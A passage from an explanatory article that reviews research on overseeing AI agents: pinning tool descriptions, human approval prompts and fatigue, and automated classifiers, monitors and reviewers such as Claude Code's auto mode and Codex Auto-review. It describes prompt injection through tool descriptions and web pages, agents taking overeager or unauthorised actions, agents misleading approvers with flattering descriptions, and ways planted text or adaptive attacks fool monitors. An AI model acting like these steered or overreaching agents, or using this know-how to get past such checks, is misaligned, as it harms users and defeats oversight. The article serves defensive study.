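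Per-action approval offers little protection here. The approval prompt shows a suitable-looking tool with the right inputs, but not the alternative the agent passed over. A careful approver would probably still say yes, even if the tool costs more or sends data to a company the user would not have picked.

Changing how the agent sees the tools works better. When Wang listed the tools' limits as separate fields and removed the sales text, GPT-5.4-nano's correct choices rose from 49% to 88% in cases with numerical limits. Warning the agent that some tools were commercial partners had a clear effect on only one of five models. Both GPT-5.4 models chose the first of two identical listings far more often than the second, so Wang recommends that tool directories also randomise the order.

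### Approving the description itself

If a description can steer the agent from step 3 onward, it makes sense to check it between steps 2 and 3, before it enters the context. In what developers call pinning, the software asks the user to approve each description when they install a server, stores the approved version, and asks again if the description changes.

It is not settled who is responsible for such a check. Shaikh and Montaruli sent five reports of related weaknesses to four organisations, which rejected all five. The maintainers of MCP's software kit replied that the protection against tools that change later is "host-side review of tool calls", which means approving each action. LangChain's maintainers replied that their library should pass on a server's text unchanged. Microsoft pointed out that the documentation for its AutoGen framework already describes MCP servers as trusted.

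In July 2025, Trail of Bits released a program that pins tool descriptions. The program, described in the company's *We built the security layer MCP always needed*, sits between the agent and the server and blocks everything from a new server until the user has reviewed its tool descriptions and general instructions. If a tool's description changes later, the program blocks that tool until the user approves the new text. If the server's general instructions change, it blocks the whole server.

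Pinning is a strong defence against a server that behaves well at first and changes its tool descriptions after gaining the user's trust, because altered text cannot reach the model without a review. Liu and colleagues' results suggest that this case matters. Attacks that altered an existing tool's description succeeded in 95% of runs, compared with 83% for attacks that came with a new tool.

The quality of the review still depends on the person reading. Shaikh and Montaruli collected 125 harmless descriptions from ten servers, so someone who connected all ten would have to read them all before starting work. Frequent updates would add more. Trail of Bits warns that users may tire of these reviews and miss something, and suggests that organisations with fast-changing servers have security engineers do them centrally. It is unclear how often the descriptions of live tools change. *Registry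 Descriptions Go Stale Unevenly* (2026) followed the text in a public directory for 89 days but did not observe the tools themselves.

Deciding what counts as suspicious is harder. A sentence telling the model to use another tool first may be an attack or ordinary advice, and the reviewer must judge it without knowing what the user will later ask for or which other tools the agent will have by then. Praise for a tool is likely to pass the review because sales language is common and breaks no rule. An approver at the moment of action has a specific call to judge, but usually can't see the descriptions that influenced it.

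Software can only partly help with reading tool descriptions. Shaikh and Montaruli built a scanner that looks for instruction-like phrases, encoded text and unusual length. It rejected 20 of their 45 attack scenarios and wrongly flagged 9 of the 125 harmless descriptions. The scanner missed some attacks because they read like company policy or used another language, and others because the text was outside the description.

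Liu and colleagues tried a filter based on LlamaGuard, a model that classifies unsafe text. It lowered the attack success rate on GPT-4o from 99.7% to 84.4%, but the rate on Gemini 2.5 Pro rose from 98.0% to 99.8%. That rise amounts to about 3 runs in 160 and could easily be chance, so it is weak evidence for their conclusion that filters can make matters worse. Their explanation for the filter's weakness is more convincing. The tool descriptions presented the harmful step as necessary for the tool to work, so the filter treated it as an ordinary requirement.

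Text can also be invisible to the reviewer. *MCP-38* (2026), a catalogue of threats to MCP, describes instructions hidden in zero-width characters, which a model can still read. This may be a smaller risk than it sounds, since attacks using Unicode encoding failed in all 209 runs in which Shaikh and Montaruli tried them. Trail of Bits' program counters a related trick by making terminal control characters visible during review.

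Another approach discards the provider's wording. *Weighing the Envelope* (2026) mentions a system called TRUSTDESC that generates each description from the tool's code. This should remove praise and planted instructions unrelated to what the tool does, but it requires access to the code, which a remote server may not provide.

Pinning a tool's description also does not prevent its behaviour from changing. *ProbeID* (2026) sent the same test calls to tools on 16 servers over several weeks. From day 22 onward, seven tools gave different answers from their original ones, although no server's reported version number had changed. Such changes can be innocent, but a user who approved the description would not learn of them. In a simulated attack in which a server changed its behaviour after approval, checking the tools' answers against earlier ones cut the share of corrupted results from 6.3%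 to 1.7%.

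## Experiments with people who approve agent actions

An approver who can't tell what steered an agent can still refuse a plainly dangerous command. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports a trial that measured how often people do this. A research vendor recruited 1,053 paid testers for a coding study in a test environment. The testers knew that the vendor was evaluating them, but not on what. Partway through each session, the software replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command, and the vendor recorded the tester's answer. Approving the prompt did not run the command.

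Only 143 testers (13.6%) blocked it, whereas Anthropic's classifier blocked 89% of the same commands.

The testers could see the danger in the prompt without a log of earlier steps or knowledge of what the agent had read. The trial therefore measures their attention and gives little guidance on cases like the invoice task, where the prompt looks harmless.

Testers who saw the dangerous command early in a session blocked it about 17% of the time, compared with about 5% for those who had already answered at least 50 prompts. Approval fatigue would produce this decline, but it explains only a small part of the failure, because about 83% of those who saw the command early also approved it. Most testers were probably not reading closely to begin with.

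Each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the decline comes from comparing different people. Anthropic does not say how the vendor chose when to make the swap. If the timing was not random, some of the decline could come from testers who reached 50 prompts because they approved everything quickly.

People might also do better at work than in this test. The testers' own files weren't at risk, and some may have assumed, correctly, that nothing in a test environment could do real harm. Anthropic doesn't report how often they refused harmless commands, so some of the 143 may have refused at random. The article calls them professional testers, but its chart caption calls them developers, so it's unclear how well they knew the commands.

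Anthropic had an interest in the trial's result because it used the trial to justify making its classifier the default. In a blog post about the announcement, *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, Willison (2026) accepts that the classifier is better than constant approvals but wants more independent confirmation of Anthropic's claims about prompt injection.

Approving a prompt is also the easiest way to keep working. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, concludes that repeated approvals may reflect habit, fatigue or pressure to deliver instead of growing trust. After one interviewee refused several requests, the agent continued with another approach, and the interviewee couldn't tell whether it still respected the limit.

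### Players who expected threats

People do much better when they know they are looking for threats. Scale X's *Suffering from Agent Permission Fatigue?* introduces a browser game in which players have 60 seconds to approve or deny a coding agent's commands. Players lose points for mistakes, and the game freezes for a few seconds after each one. Wauters (2026) analysed about 409,000 decisions from more than 40,000 plays in *Humans missed 1 in 3 threats approving AI agent commands*. About 34% of the commands were threats, and the average player missed a third of them.

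| Kind of threat | Share missed |
|---|---|
| Obvious destruction, such as deleting the whole disk | 11.7% |
| Lasting changes to the system, such as a new scheduled job | 23.8% |
| Sending data out or running unknown code | 33.4% |
| Reading files outside the project, such as stored credentials | 35.0% |

The first row is the fairest comparison with Anthropic's trial because the danger is plain in both. Players caught about 88% of these commands, while the testers caught 14%. Some of that gap may be because players chose to play and could play more than once.

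Another part of it comes from how common the threats were. Psychologists have long known that people miss more targets when targets are rare, for example when looking for weapons in images of baggage. Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026), in *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect*, combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications to find out why. They used two standard measures:

$$d' = z(H) - z(F), \qquad c = -\tfrac12\,[\,z(H) + z(F)\,]$$

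$H$ is the share of dangerous commands an approver blocks, and $F$ is the share of harmless commands they block. The function $z$ converts a share into standard deviations on a normal curve, so 50% becomes 0 and 84% becomes about 1. $d'$ measures how well the approver tells the two kinds of command apart, and $c$ measures how reluctant they are to block anything.

When targets were rare, $c$ rose by 1.8 standard deviations on average, while $d'$ did not change reliably. Smaller studies tended to find larger shifts, so the true rise may be smaller. The pattern still suggests that people who rarely see a threat keep their ability to recognise one but demand more evidence before they object.

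Suppose an approver has a $d'$ of 1.5. With $c$ at 0, they block 77% of dangerous commands and 23% of harmless ones. If $c$ rises to 1.5, they block 23% of dangerous commands and 1% of harmless ones. Someone whose agent almost never proposes anything dangerous has good reason to prefer the second setting, because blocking 23% of harmless commands would make the agent nearly useless.

Many players instead blocked too many safe commands. They blocked 45% of requests to clear out old build files, which is routine, and 59% of requests to download packages from a company's internal server. About 35% of players caught every threat, but only 21% did so while blocking no more than a fifth of the safe commands.

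Rarity probably doesn't explain the whole gap, though. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* describes the classic experiment, in which misses rose from 7% to 30% when targets fell from 50% of trials to 1%. The gap between 12% in the game and 86% in Anthropic's trial is far larger. The warning probably accounts for much of the rest, since players knew their job was to spot threats, while the testers thought theirs was to write code.

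The time limit should have had the opposite effect, since players had about six seconds per command and would probably have caught even more without it. Their miss rate fell over the first few commands and rose again toward the end of a game. Wauters sees the rise as a sign of fatigue but notes that players may also have rushed as time ran out.

An experiment with no time limit and no warning about threats supports this reading. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), people from outside the software industry supervised a simulated assistant through a day of 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had asked for. The 34 participants who decided on every action blocked 59.6% of the overreaching actions and allowed 94.1% of the actions the task required. They had already answered questions about what an assistant should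 be allowed to do, which probably put them on alert.

Their answers varied widely with the action. Thirty of the 34 approved an unrequested call to the airport to confirm a flight, but only seven approved an unrequested public post saying that the user was travelling. They seem to have judged actions more by whether they were helpful or harmful than by whether anyone had requested them. An agent steered toward an action that looks helpful would therefore be more likely to get approval.

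Yan also had 35 people set rules in advance for spending, sending, deleting and reading private data. They chose "ask me" for 114 of their 140 rules, and when the assistant asked, they approved 67% of the unrequested actions, compared with 40% among people who decided on every action. The groups are not fully comparable, because some of the 35 joined later without random assignment and saw only the actions their own rules sent to them. Still, under an "ask me" rule, the same person decides at the same point, when the assistant proposes the action.

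The command that players of the game missed most often ran a project script called "analyze". The command itself is ordinary, but the script sent data to an outside address. The agent's history, just above the prompt, showed what the script contained, but with six seconds per decision, 64.7% of players still approved the command. Players missed the three threats of this kind 52.5% of the time, compared with 28.4% for other attempts to send data out or run unknown code.

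### Overseeing an agent on deceptive websites

In these experiments, people judged one request after another. Tang, Chen and colleagues (2025) built websites containing 16 kinds of dark pattern for *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents*, a study presented at the CHI 2026 conference. Dark patterns are designs that manipulate users, such as a box for sharing data that is already ticked. Each of the 22 participants did eight tasks alone and oversaw an agent on eight others, without knowing that the study was about manipulation.

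The agent was OpenAI's Operator, which uses websites by clicking and typing. Participants watched recordings of it and could pause them. Letting the recording continue counted as approval, and skipping the task counted as disagreement.

Averaged over the 16 designs, people avoided the manipulation 72% of the time alone and 85% of the time when overseeing Operator. The rate rose for ten designs, stayed at 100% for four and fell for two. But much of the credit belongs to the agent. In an earlier phase of the study, Operator had avoided 11 of the designs without help, so for those a participant mostly had to let it continue. For the other five, it had stopped to ask the user. These are the cases in which a person's judgement mattered most:

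| Design | Avoided when working alone | Avoided when overseeing |
|---|---|---|
| Settings chosen in advance | 33.3% | 80.0% |
| Confusingly worded question | 45.5% | 81.8% |
| Pressure to disclose information | 25.0% | 50.0% |
| Important information disguised | 20.0% | 33.3% |
| Registration that only seems compulsory | 40.0% | 25.0% |

The average for these five rose from 33% to 54%. Each figure comes from only about 11 people, so one person can move it by nine points. Oversight seems to have helped, but participants still fell for almost half of the manipulations that the agent had left to the user.

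Participants often avoided a manipulation they hadn't noticed by stopping the task when the agent did something unexpected, such as accepting terms without scrolling through them. Stopping had no consequences for them in the study, but a customer who stops a purchase has to start again or go without the item.

Oversight also narrowed participants' attention to whatever the agent was doing. Several looked only at the product the agent had chosen, and one said of the alternatives, "I did not even see other ones." Another approved the agent's choice of trash bags and, when back on the website later, realised that they were probably too small. When asked whether they had noticed anything manipulative, participants said no in 66% of the tasks they oversaw and 59% of those they did alone. That difference could be due to chance, so the interviews are better evidence of narrowed attention than the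 ratings.

The screen added to the problem by showing the agent's written plan on one side and its actions on the other. Eight participants described switching back and forth between them, and thirteen said they had to guess why the agent did what it did. The effort they spent working out the agent's reasons left less for checking the website.

The agent's path therefore determines which evidence an approver looks at. If planted text leads the agent to a particular supplier, the approver will tend to examine that supplier's page and not the ones the agent skipped.

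### Showing the combined effect

An approval prompt could instead collect the relevant evidence for the approver. Hossain and colleagues built a display that does this for cumulative violations. Unlike local violations, these are not visible in the request itself.

In the invoice task, the display first quotes the user's restriction, "summary totals only". Below that, it shows the exact file and recipient next to a list of the steps that produced report.csv. Just above the buttons, it shows the combined effect: an attachment built from raw invoice rows would go to the auditor. The display leaves the approver to decide whether this breaks the restriction. Each statement links to the recorded steps behind it.

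Eighty unpaid volunteers tested four versions of the prompt, 20 per version. Each person made 12 decisions, half of them about violations, for a total of 960.

| What the prompt showed | Violations approved | Harmless requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 s |
| The exact arguments as well | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 s |
| The user's restriction and a full log as well | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 s |
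| The same facts, arranged around the combined effect | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 s |

Better prompts could lower the first column merely by making people refuse more. Applying Caruso and colleagues' two measures to the pooled answers tests this. $d'$ rises from about 1.3 with the short description to 1.8 with the combined effect, so people also became better at telling violations from harmless requests.

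Most of the improvement came from adding facts. The last two versions contain the same facts, so the difference between them measures the effect of how the facts are arranged. People approved 39 of 120 violations with the log and 29 of 120 with the combined effect. After adjustment for other factors, the reduction was 7.9 percentage points, but the 95% interval runs from a reduction of 19.7 points to an increase of 3.8. The arrangement may have had no effect on unsafe approvals, although it did make decisions about five seconds faster.

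For cumulative violations alone, people approved 29 of 80 with the log and 22 of 80 with the combined effect stated just above the buttons, so more than a quarter still got through. Where a violation depended on a chain of several steps, people approved 7 of 30 with either version. Hossain and colleagues suggest that one sentence may be too short to convey such a chain.

The study's conditions also favoured careful reading, since nobody had to answer more than a few prompts and half of the requests were violations. In a session with 50 prompts, reading the new display would take about 28 minutes, compared with 14 for the short description. People already tired of prompts might not read it.

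The volunteers always saw correct statements. In practice, software has to work out the combined effect, and Hossain and colleagues tested separately whether their monitor could. It uses recorded tool calls and never the agent's own account of them. Of 120 requests that were violations, it flagged 107, missed 7 and returned "unknown" for 6. It also raised false alarms on 5 of 120 harmless requests. For the 80 cumulative violations, its success depended heavily on what it had to work with:

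| Condition | Cumulative violations flagged, out of 80 |
|---|---|
| Complete monitor and records | 69 |
| Attacks adapted to the monitor | 60 |
| Some events missing from the records | 51 |
| No links between files and their sources | 48 |
| No comparison with the user's restriction | 30 |
| No running record of earlier steps | 16 |

When the monitor misses a connection, the display leaves out the fact the approver needs to recognize the violation. A rough calculation suggests how often people would then approve violations. In the study, people approved 27.5% of cumulative violations when the statement was complete, and 55% of all violations with the short description. If the 55% rate also applies when the connection is missing, people would approve about 31% overall with complete records and about 37% with some events missing, which is no better than the 36% for the plain log. These estimates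 may be too high, because the display is meant to show gaps in the record, or too low, because a confident summary could discourage people from looking further.

Hossain and colleagues acknowledge that danger and call for a study that uses deliberately wrong or incomplete summaries. Planted text cannot rewrite their monitor's records, but it could lead an agent to move data through a tool the monitor does not observe. Planted text could steer a summary even more easily if the agent wrote it.

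The monitor can also block requests without asking anyone. In tests with two small models from 2024 and 2025, this cut the number of runs with a violation from 52 to 6 out of 120 for one model and from 58 to 7 out of 120 for the other. Each agent also completed four fewer harmless tasks. Hossain and colleagues suggest letting the monitor block clear violations and asking people only about the cases it marks "unknown", which would also reduce the number of prompts.

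### What a better prompt can repair

Better wording helps less with inattention than with the other failures. Inattention explains most of Anthropic's result and probably much of the trouble with the "analyze" script, since in both cases the screen already showed the danger.

People are somewhat more likely to notice a compromised agent when a warning interrupts them. In *Are You Sure?* (Li, Dai and colleagues, 2026), 303 people worked with agents that the researchers had compromised, for example by hiding text in a résumé to sway a hiring decision. The researchers then asked whether anything had seemed unusual. Only 8.6% of people who saw just a notice at the start had noticed a problem. The rate was 20% with a reminder beside every answer and 25% with an alert that interrupted the work when the agent's output was suspicious. The paper gives two conflicting sets of group sizes, so the differences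 between the warnings are less certain than the low rates overall.

The alerts worked best where checking was easy. They raised the share of people who noticed a manipulated cover letter from 6% to 40%, but raised the share who noticed a manipulated travel booking only from 8% to 15%. Many people who noticed nothing said the alerts had made them trust the system more. Alerts that appear often without an obvious reason could therefore reassure people instead of warning them.

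Another remedy is to plant test cases, as airports do when they project images of weapons into X-rays of real bags. Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, tried this with 102 students who searched for a letter T among Ls. Adding 50 test cases to 250 ordinary trials, with the answer shown after each one, made the students better at finding the rare real targets. In a second experiment with two kinds of target, the benefit depended on how often each kind appeared among the test cases. An agent product could plant dangerous commands in the same way, but users would have even more prompts to review. These results suggest that users would learn to catch commands like the planted ones, but probably not an ordinary email with the wrong file attached.

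A better prompt helps most when the approver is missing information, as the fall in unsafe approvals from 55.0% to 32.5% shows. But the software must have the missing fact, and the approver must see why it matters. In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), 36 people checked an agent's work by running tests and inspecting outputs, but never produced the evidence that would have exposed a hidden defect. They were about as confident on the tasks where they missed defects as on the others. They were already paying attention, so telling them to be more careful would have done little, but a prompt that pointed to the missing test might have helped.

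An agent can mislead the person approving its actions by describing an action in flattering terms, or by following a path that keeps the alternatives out of view. An approval prompt can fix the first problem by showing the action's recorded effects instead of the agent's description. To fix the second, it would also have to show the options the agent passed over, such as other suppliers it found. Participants in the dark-patterns study asked for something similar, and one wanted the agent to present its top three choices and let the user pick.

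A clearer display can itself mislead people. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026), people missed errors when they had only a list of the agent's steps. A redesigned display made them more confident, especially when they were wrong. One possible reason is that its green check marks sometimes wrongly indicated that the agent had met a requirement.

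## Tests of automated checks, by what the check is shown

In Anthropic's trial with paid testers, Claude Code's classifier blocked dangerous commands as reliably late in a session as early on, while the testers became less reliable. But an automated check can use only the information its developer gives it, and developers disagree about what to include. Some checks use only the proposed action, while others also use the user's messages, the full transcript, the agent's written reasoning or its model's internal states.

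Researchers measure these checks by two error rates. The false-negative rate is the share of dangerous actions a check lets through, and the false-positive rate is the share of harmless actions it blocks.

### The action alone

A check that reads only the proposed action is hard to steer, because planted text reaches it only if the agent copies that text into the call. But it also has little information to judge the action by. *Shall We Approve?* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who asks a coding agent to remove old build files and recompile a program. The agent proposes `make clean && make`, a routine command that follows instructions stored in the project. Those instructions delete only the build folder in one project but delete the source code and its history in another, and a check that reads only the command must treat the two cases alike.

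Wu and colleagues built 102 dangerous tasks on this pattern. In each, the user asks the agent to run a tool whose code also deletes or overwrites a file it should leave alone. Each task has a harmless twin with the same request and command but a safe tool. The agent ran on GLM-5.3-Flash and the approver on GPT-5.6 Luna, both from 2026. Without an approver, 71.6% of the dangerous tasks ended in harm.

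| What the approver read | Dangerous tasks that ended in harm | Harmless twins blocked |
|---|---|---|
| The command | 44.1% | 52.0% |
| The full dialogue | 17.6% | 61.8% |
| The full dialogue and a model's prediction of the effects | 3.9% | 61.8% |
| The full dialogue and the observed effects | 7.8% | 1.0% |
| The command and the observed effects | 1.0% | 0% |

Showing the approver the dialogue prevented a lot of harm, but the approver also blocked more of the harmless counterparts, so part of the gain probably came from blocking more overall. Showing it the observed effects was the only change that reduced both missed harm and mistaken blocks.

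Wu and colleagues' system, Caper, observes each command's effects by running it in a sealed container with no network access, then gives the approver a short report of what changed. If the approver allows the command, Caper keeps the result. Otherwise it restores the container to its earlier state and sends the agent the reason. This adds about half a second to each allowed command. When the model instead predicted the effects from the code, it prevented as much harm but was too unsure to approve most of the harmless twins.

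When the approver could see the effects, it did slightly better without the dialogue, with one harmful outcome instead of eight, but each task ran only once. The user's request also matters less in this benchmark than it usually does, because every harm in it is damage to a file that nobody wanted changed. If a command deletes a folder of photos, the approver has to know whether the user asked for that.

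On a broader benchmark of 682 tasks, 19.7% ended in harm with no approver and 6.7% with Caper. Five systems that judged from text alone reduced the harm rate only to between 14.8% and 18.8%.

If the agent in the invoice task built report.csv with a shell command, Caper's report could show the raw rows entering the file before the agent tried to send it. But Caper covers only shell commands, and it can't undo anything that leaves the container. Malicious code could also do nothing harmful on the run Caper reports and cause damage on a later one, or print text meant to sway the approver. Wu and colleagues did not test attackers who adapt in these ways.

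### The user's messages and the agent's actions

Claude Code's auto mode gives its classifier the user's messages as well as the agent's tool calls. Anthropic described the path of a call in March 2026:

1. Exempt calls, such as file searches and edits inside the project folder, run at once, as do calls that the user's narrower rules allow.
2. Every other call goes to the classifier, which first gives a one-word answer. Its instructions at this stage are to err on the side of blocking.
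3. If that answer is to block, the classifier reads the same material again and reasons through it before deciding.
4. When the classifier blocks a call, the agent receives the reason and looks for a safer way to continue. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, Claude Code turns to the user.
5. When a call runs, a separate probe scans its result for planted instructions. If the result looks suspicious, the probe adds a warning before the agent reads it.

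The classifier is instructed to judge a call by its actual effect. If the agent writes a script and then runs it, the classifier considers the script's contents. Anything the agent chose for itself counts as unauthorised until the user authorises it.

Anthropic hides tool results and the agent's explanations from the classifier, so planted text can reach it only through the call itself. To be approved, the call has to look like something the user wanted, as sending report.csv to the auditor might. The protection is therefore weakest when the harmful action closely resembles the intended one.

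The drawback is that the classifier can't trace the source of a detail such as the name of a job to cancel. If the agent pays a supplier, the classifier can't tell whether the account number came from the supplier's invoice or a planted note.

The classifier is also not shown code that was in the project before the agent started. Wu and colleagues ran Claude Code in auto mode on their 102 dangerous tasks, with GPT-5.6 Luna in place of Anthropic's classifier model, and 62.7% ended in harm. When Caper made the decisions instead, 6.9% did. Because of the substitution, this tests the effect of what auto mode's classifier is shown, not how well Anthropic's own model judges.

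The classifier has to check a subagent's assignment as well as its actions and its report, because the main agent's instructions take the place of the user's messages inside the subagent. If a steered agent told a subagent to send out the raw invoices, a classifier monitoring only the subagent would treat that instruction as the user's. Before the subagent starts, the classifier can still compare the assignment with the user's own messages.

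### How often auto mode is wrong

Anthropic published its first error rates in March 2026, for the first stage of the classifier alone and for both stages together.

| Test set | Error measured | First stage only | Both stages |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 real tool calls by Anthropic staff | Harmless calls blocked | 8.5% | 0.4% |
| 52 real overeager actions | Dangerous calls allowed | 6.6% | 17% |
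| 1,000 synthetic attempts to leak data | Dangerous calls allowed | 1.8% | 5.7% |

Suppose an agent makes 10,000 calls, of which 10 are dangerous in the same way as the 52 real actions. The first stage alone would miss fewer than one of the 10 but would block about 850 harmless calls. Adding the second stage would reduce the harmless calls blocked to about 40 but let through about one more dangerous call, for a total of about two. Only about eight of the 48 blocked calls would be dangerous. Anthropic can accept this ratio because the agent usually needs just one more attempt after a false block.

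The 17% is the least certain of these figures. With 52 cases, the 95% interval runs from about 9% to 30%, or one to three of the 10 dangerous calls. Anthropic also collected the 52 cases from sessions in which an employee had refused the action or someone had flagged it afterward, so the set leaves out any dangerous action that nobody noticed.

In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier identified the danger but wrongly treated the user as having agreed to it. For example, a user who asks an agent to clean up a proposed code change has not agreed to let it overwrite the project's history. In the invoice task, the classifier could treat the user's approval of the auditor as approval of whatever the agent attaches. Anthropic tried to fix this by rewording the classifier's instructions but found no version whose benefits outweighed its drawbacks.

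Automated checks do much worse when the user's request is vague. *Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested auto mode with 128 prompts in which the user's goal was clear but the limits were not, and examined 253 actions that changed something. Auto mode let through 81.0% of the actions that went too far. More than a third of the 253 were edits inside the project, which never reach the classifier. Of the 160 actions it reviewed, the classifier missed 70.3% of the dangerous ones and blocked 31.9% of the harmless ones. The worst results came from cleanup tasks, where agents often edited files directly because the usual command was unavailable.

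Ji and colleagues deliberately chose ambiguous cases, so they do not think their results contradict Anthropic's 17%. Still, when a user gives short, loose instructions, the situation may be closer to their test than to Anthropic's.

### Attacks on auto mode

By August 2026, Anthropic had tested auto mode in several other ways. In the trial with paid testers, the classifier blocked 89% of the dangerous commands. The testers had caught only 6 of the 116 dangerous commands it allowed, so a second review by equally inattentive people would have helped very little.

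Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, inserted synthetic attacks into records of real coding sessions and shared some of the successful ones with Anthropic. In response, Anthropic gave the classifier more information about the user's environment, such as whether a code repository is public and whether it holds uncommitted work. On attacks Anthropic had never seen, the new version caught about half of those the old one had missed, but missed about 2% of those the old one had caught. Across all the attacks, including the shared ones, the miss rate fell from 12% to 7%.

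Anthropic also commissioned Trajectory Labs to run 72 prompt-injection scenarios ten times each. None of the 720 attempts succeeded against Claude Fable 5, Opus 5 or Sonnet 5 in auto mode, while 5.83% succeeded against GPT-5.6 Sol with Auto-review, the Codex setting in which a model approves actions.

This comparison is weak evidence about which approval system is better. With approvals switched off, the attacks succeeded against the Claude models only 0.09% of the time on average, so auto mode had almost nothing left to block. GPT-5.6 Sol's rate was 19.03% in Codex's Full Access mode and 5.83% with Auto-review. The test is therefore stronger evidence for OpenAI's safeguards than for Anthropic's, although some of GPT-5.6 Sol's drop may come from the limits Codex places on the agent whenever Auto-review is on. OpenAI had released a newer version of Auto-review by the time Anthropic published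 the results.

The attacks were developed against an older model, Claude Opus 4.7, so the zero result does not cover attackers who adapt to auto mode. According to *Claude Code Auto Mode Is Not a Security Boundary*, a researcher later reported successful attacks on auto mode in small samples, and Anthropic replied that the classifier is a best-effort safeguard, not a security guarantee.

### The full transcript

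OpenAI made nearly the opposite choice about context. According to OpenAI, Codex's reviewer is a second Codex agent that reads the user's messages, the main agent's visible updates, and relevant tool calls with their results. It can also look up missing facts, but rarely does. The reviewer may therefore be able to trace an account number to the page it came from, but text planted on that page can also reach the reviewer.

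Auto-review covers only requests to leave the sandbox, where Codex may work without approval. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with figures from inside OpenAI. Of 10,000 actions, 9,280 stay in the sandbox and get no review. The reviewer approves 713 of the other 720 and refuses seven. After the refusals, the agent finds a safer way to continue in four cases and stops to ask the user in three.

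In safety tests on synthetic cases, the reviewer refused 90.3% of overeager actions and 99.3% of actions that came from prompt injections and would have run outside code, stolen secrets or uploaded data. The second figure fell to 90.2% when the test also included deletions and tampering with data, though Trębacz and colleagues considered most of the extra misses too minor to need blocking.

The reviewer could still resist at least some planted text when it was allowed to read tool results. But Trębacz and colleagues report that people and AI systems looking for weaknesses found ways to mislead it into approving commands. OpenAI and Anthropic used different test cases, so their figures can't establish which reviewer is shown the better information.

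Agents that operate a computer by mouse and keyboard need a check with more context, because a click's coordinates mean nothing without the screen. In *When Actions Go Off-Task*, Ning, Jones and colleagues (2026) built a detector for these agents called DeAction. It looks for any action that does not serve the user's request, whether caused by planted text or the agent's own mistake.

DeAction reads the request, the current screenshot, the proposed action and a running summary of earlier steps. A quick check approves obviously acceptable actions. For the rest, a model looks for planted instructions on the screen, works out what the action means, predicts its result and compares that with the request. If the action seems wrong, DeAction explains why and the agent tries again.

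On 2,264 human-labelled actions, the best version of DeAction caught 76.8% of the off-task ones, and 89.9% of its alarms were correct. However, 44% of the labelled actions were off-task, far more than in ordinary use. These figures imply a false-positive rate of about 7%. At these rates, if 10 of 10,000 actions were off-task, DeAction would catch about eight of them and raise about 680 false alarms.

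Agents recovered well from these alarms in live tests. When a web page or document contained planted instructions, DeAction cut the attack success rate from 60% to 6% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and from 42% to 4% for OpenAI's computer-use agent. On ordinary tasks, Claude's success rate fell from 42.9% to 40.7%, while the OpenAI agent's rose from 26.0% to 30.7%. DeAction took about 7 of the 28 seconds in an average step.

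DeAction's view of the screen also let planted text mislead it. In one case, a user asked an agent to download a dataset and referred it to a document for the details. The agent had already downloaded the file, but planted text in the document presented opening ten terminal windows as part of the process. DeAction read the document, took the text as guidance and approved the action. A check that could not see the document might have treated the extra windows as suspicious, but it would also have struggled to judge the legitimate steps, because the user had left the details to that document.

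### How much context to include

Developers have compared checks given different inputs, with conflicting results. When Anthropic added the agent's messages and tool results to its classifier's input, the classifier did worse on overeager actions. Anthropic suggests that a shorter transcript is easier to read and contains less of the agent's own framing. The classifier missed the fewest dangerous actions when it was shown only tool calls, but it also blocked actions that users had plainly asked for.

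Ning and colleagues varied what DeAction was shown about earlier steps. It performed worst with a list of past actions, better when past screenshots were added, and best with short written summaries of each step. Each summary took 41 tokens, compared with over 1,000 for a screenshot.

Some of this disagreement probably arises because some actions are easier to understand on their own than others. A command that deletes a named database is fairly clear, a mouse click is not, and `make clean` is in between. The source of the context also matters. Anthropic's classifier did worse when it was shown text that the agent had written or read, but better when the surrounding software gave it facts about the repository. Planted text cannot easily change those facts.

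### Written reasoning

Many models write out their reasoning before they act, and a monitor could search it for signs of trouble. Neither Claude Code's classifier nor Codex's reviewer receives the agent's private reasoning, but Anthropic and OpenAI both describe monitoring it as a useful addition.

Trębacz and colleagues warn that a model with hidden intentions could write a request that looks harmless, or do damage inside the sandbox, where Auto-review does not check actions. They recommend monitoring the model's reasoning as one way to address these risks. Anthropic argues that checks on reasoning and checks on actions fail in different cases. A reasoning monitor could catch a model that states a bad intention before taking a harmless-looking action, while a check on actions could catch a model that hides its reasoning but does something plainly forbidden. Neither article reports a test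 of the two used together.

A reasoning monitor would help more against steering when the agent notices the planted text. Claude Sonnet 5 noticed it in some of Shaikh and Montaruli's successful attacks, and a monitor that read its remarks could have blocked those calls. But in Fayyazi and colleagues' experiment, gpt-oss-20b almost never expressed doubt. An agent that mistakes an attacker's instruction for the user's will write reasoning that looks the same as when it is obeying the user.

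A steered agent can also repeat the attacker's arguments in its reasoning, where the monitor will read them. Anthropic avoids this problem by hiding the agent's prose from its classifier. A developer could limit the risk by letting the monitor use the reasoning only as evidence against an action. The monitor could then block an action because the agent mentioned a suspicious instruction, but could never approve one because the agent claimed the user had already agreed.

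### Internal states

A model's internal states are the numbers it computes as it reads, and they change with each new piece of text even if the model writes nothing about it. *Beyond the Black Box* (2026) proposes reading these states just before each tool call to estimate the risk, then allowing the call, sending it for review or blocking it.

Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Representation Transitions Reveal Emerging Safety Risks in Multi-Turn LLM Agents*, look instead for the point at which new context turns an agent toward harm. Their system, DART, scores each user message or tool result by how it changes the model's state, and adds up the scores:

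$$r_i = (h_{i+1} - h_i) \cdot u, \qquad A_t = \sum_{i \le t} r_i$$

Here $h_i$ is the state before the new text arrives, $h_{i+1}$ is the state afterward, and $u$ is a direction found by comparing harmful runs with harmless ones. A positive score $r_i$ means the text moved the model toward the states typical of harmful runs. DART raises an alarm when the total, $A_t$, passes a threshold, so either one large shift or several small ones can trigger it. It then finds the text with the highest score and adds a reminder for the agent not to act on it.

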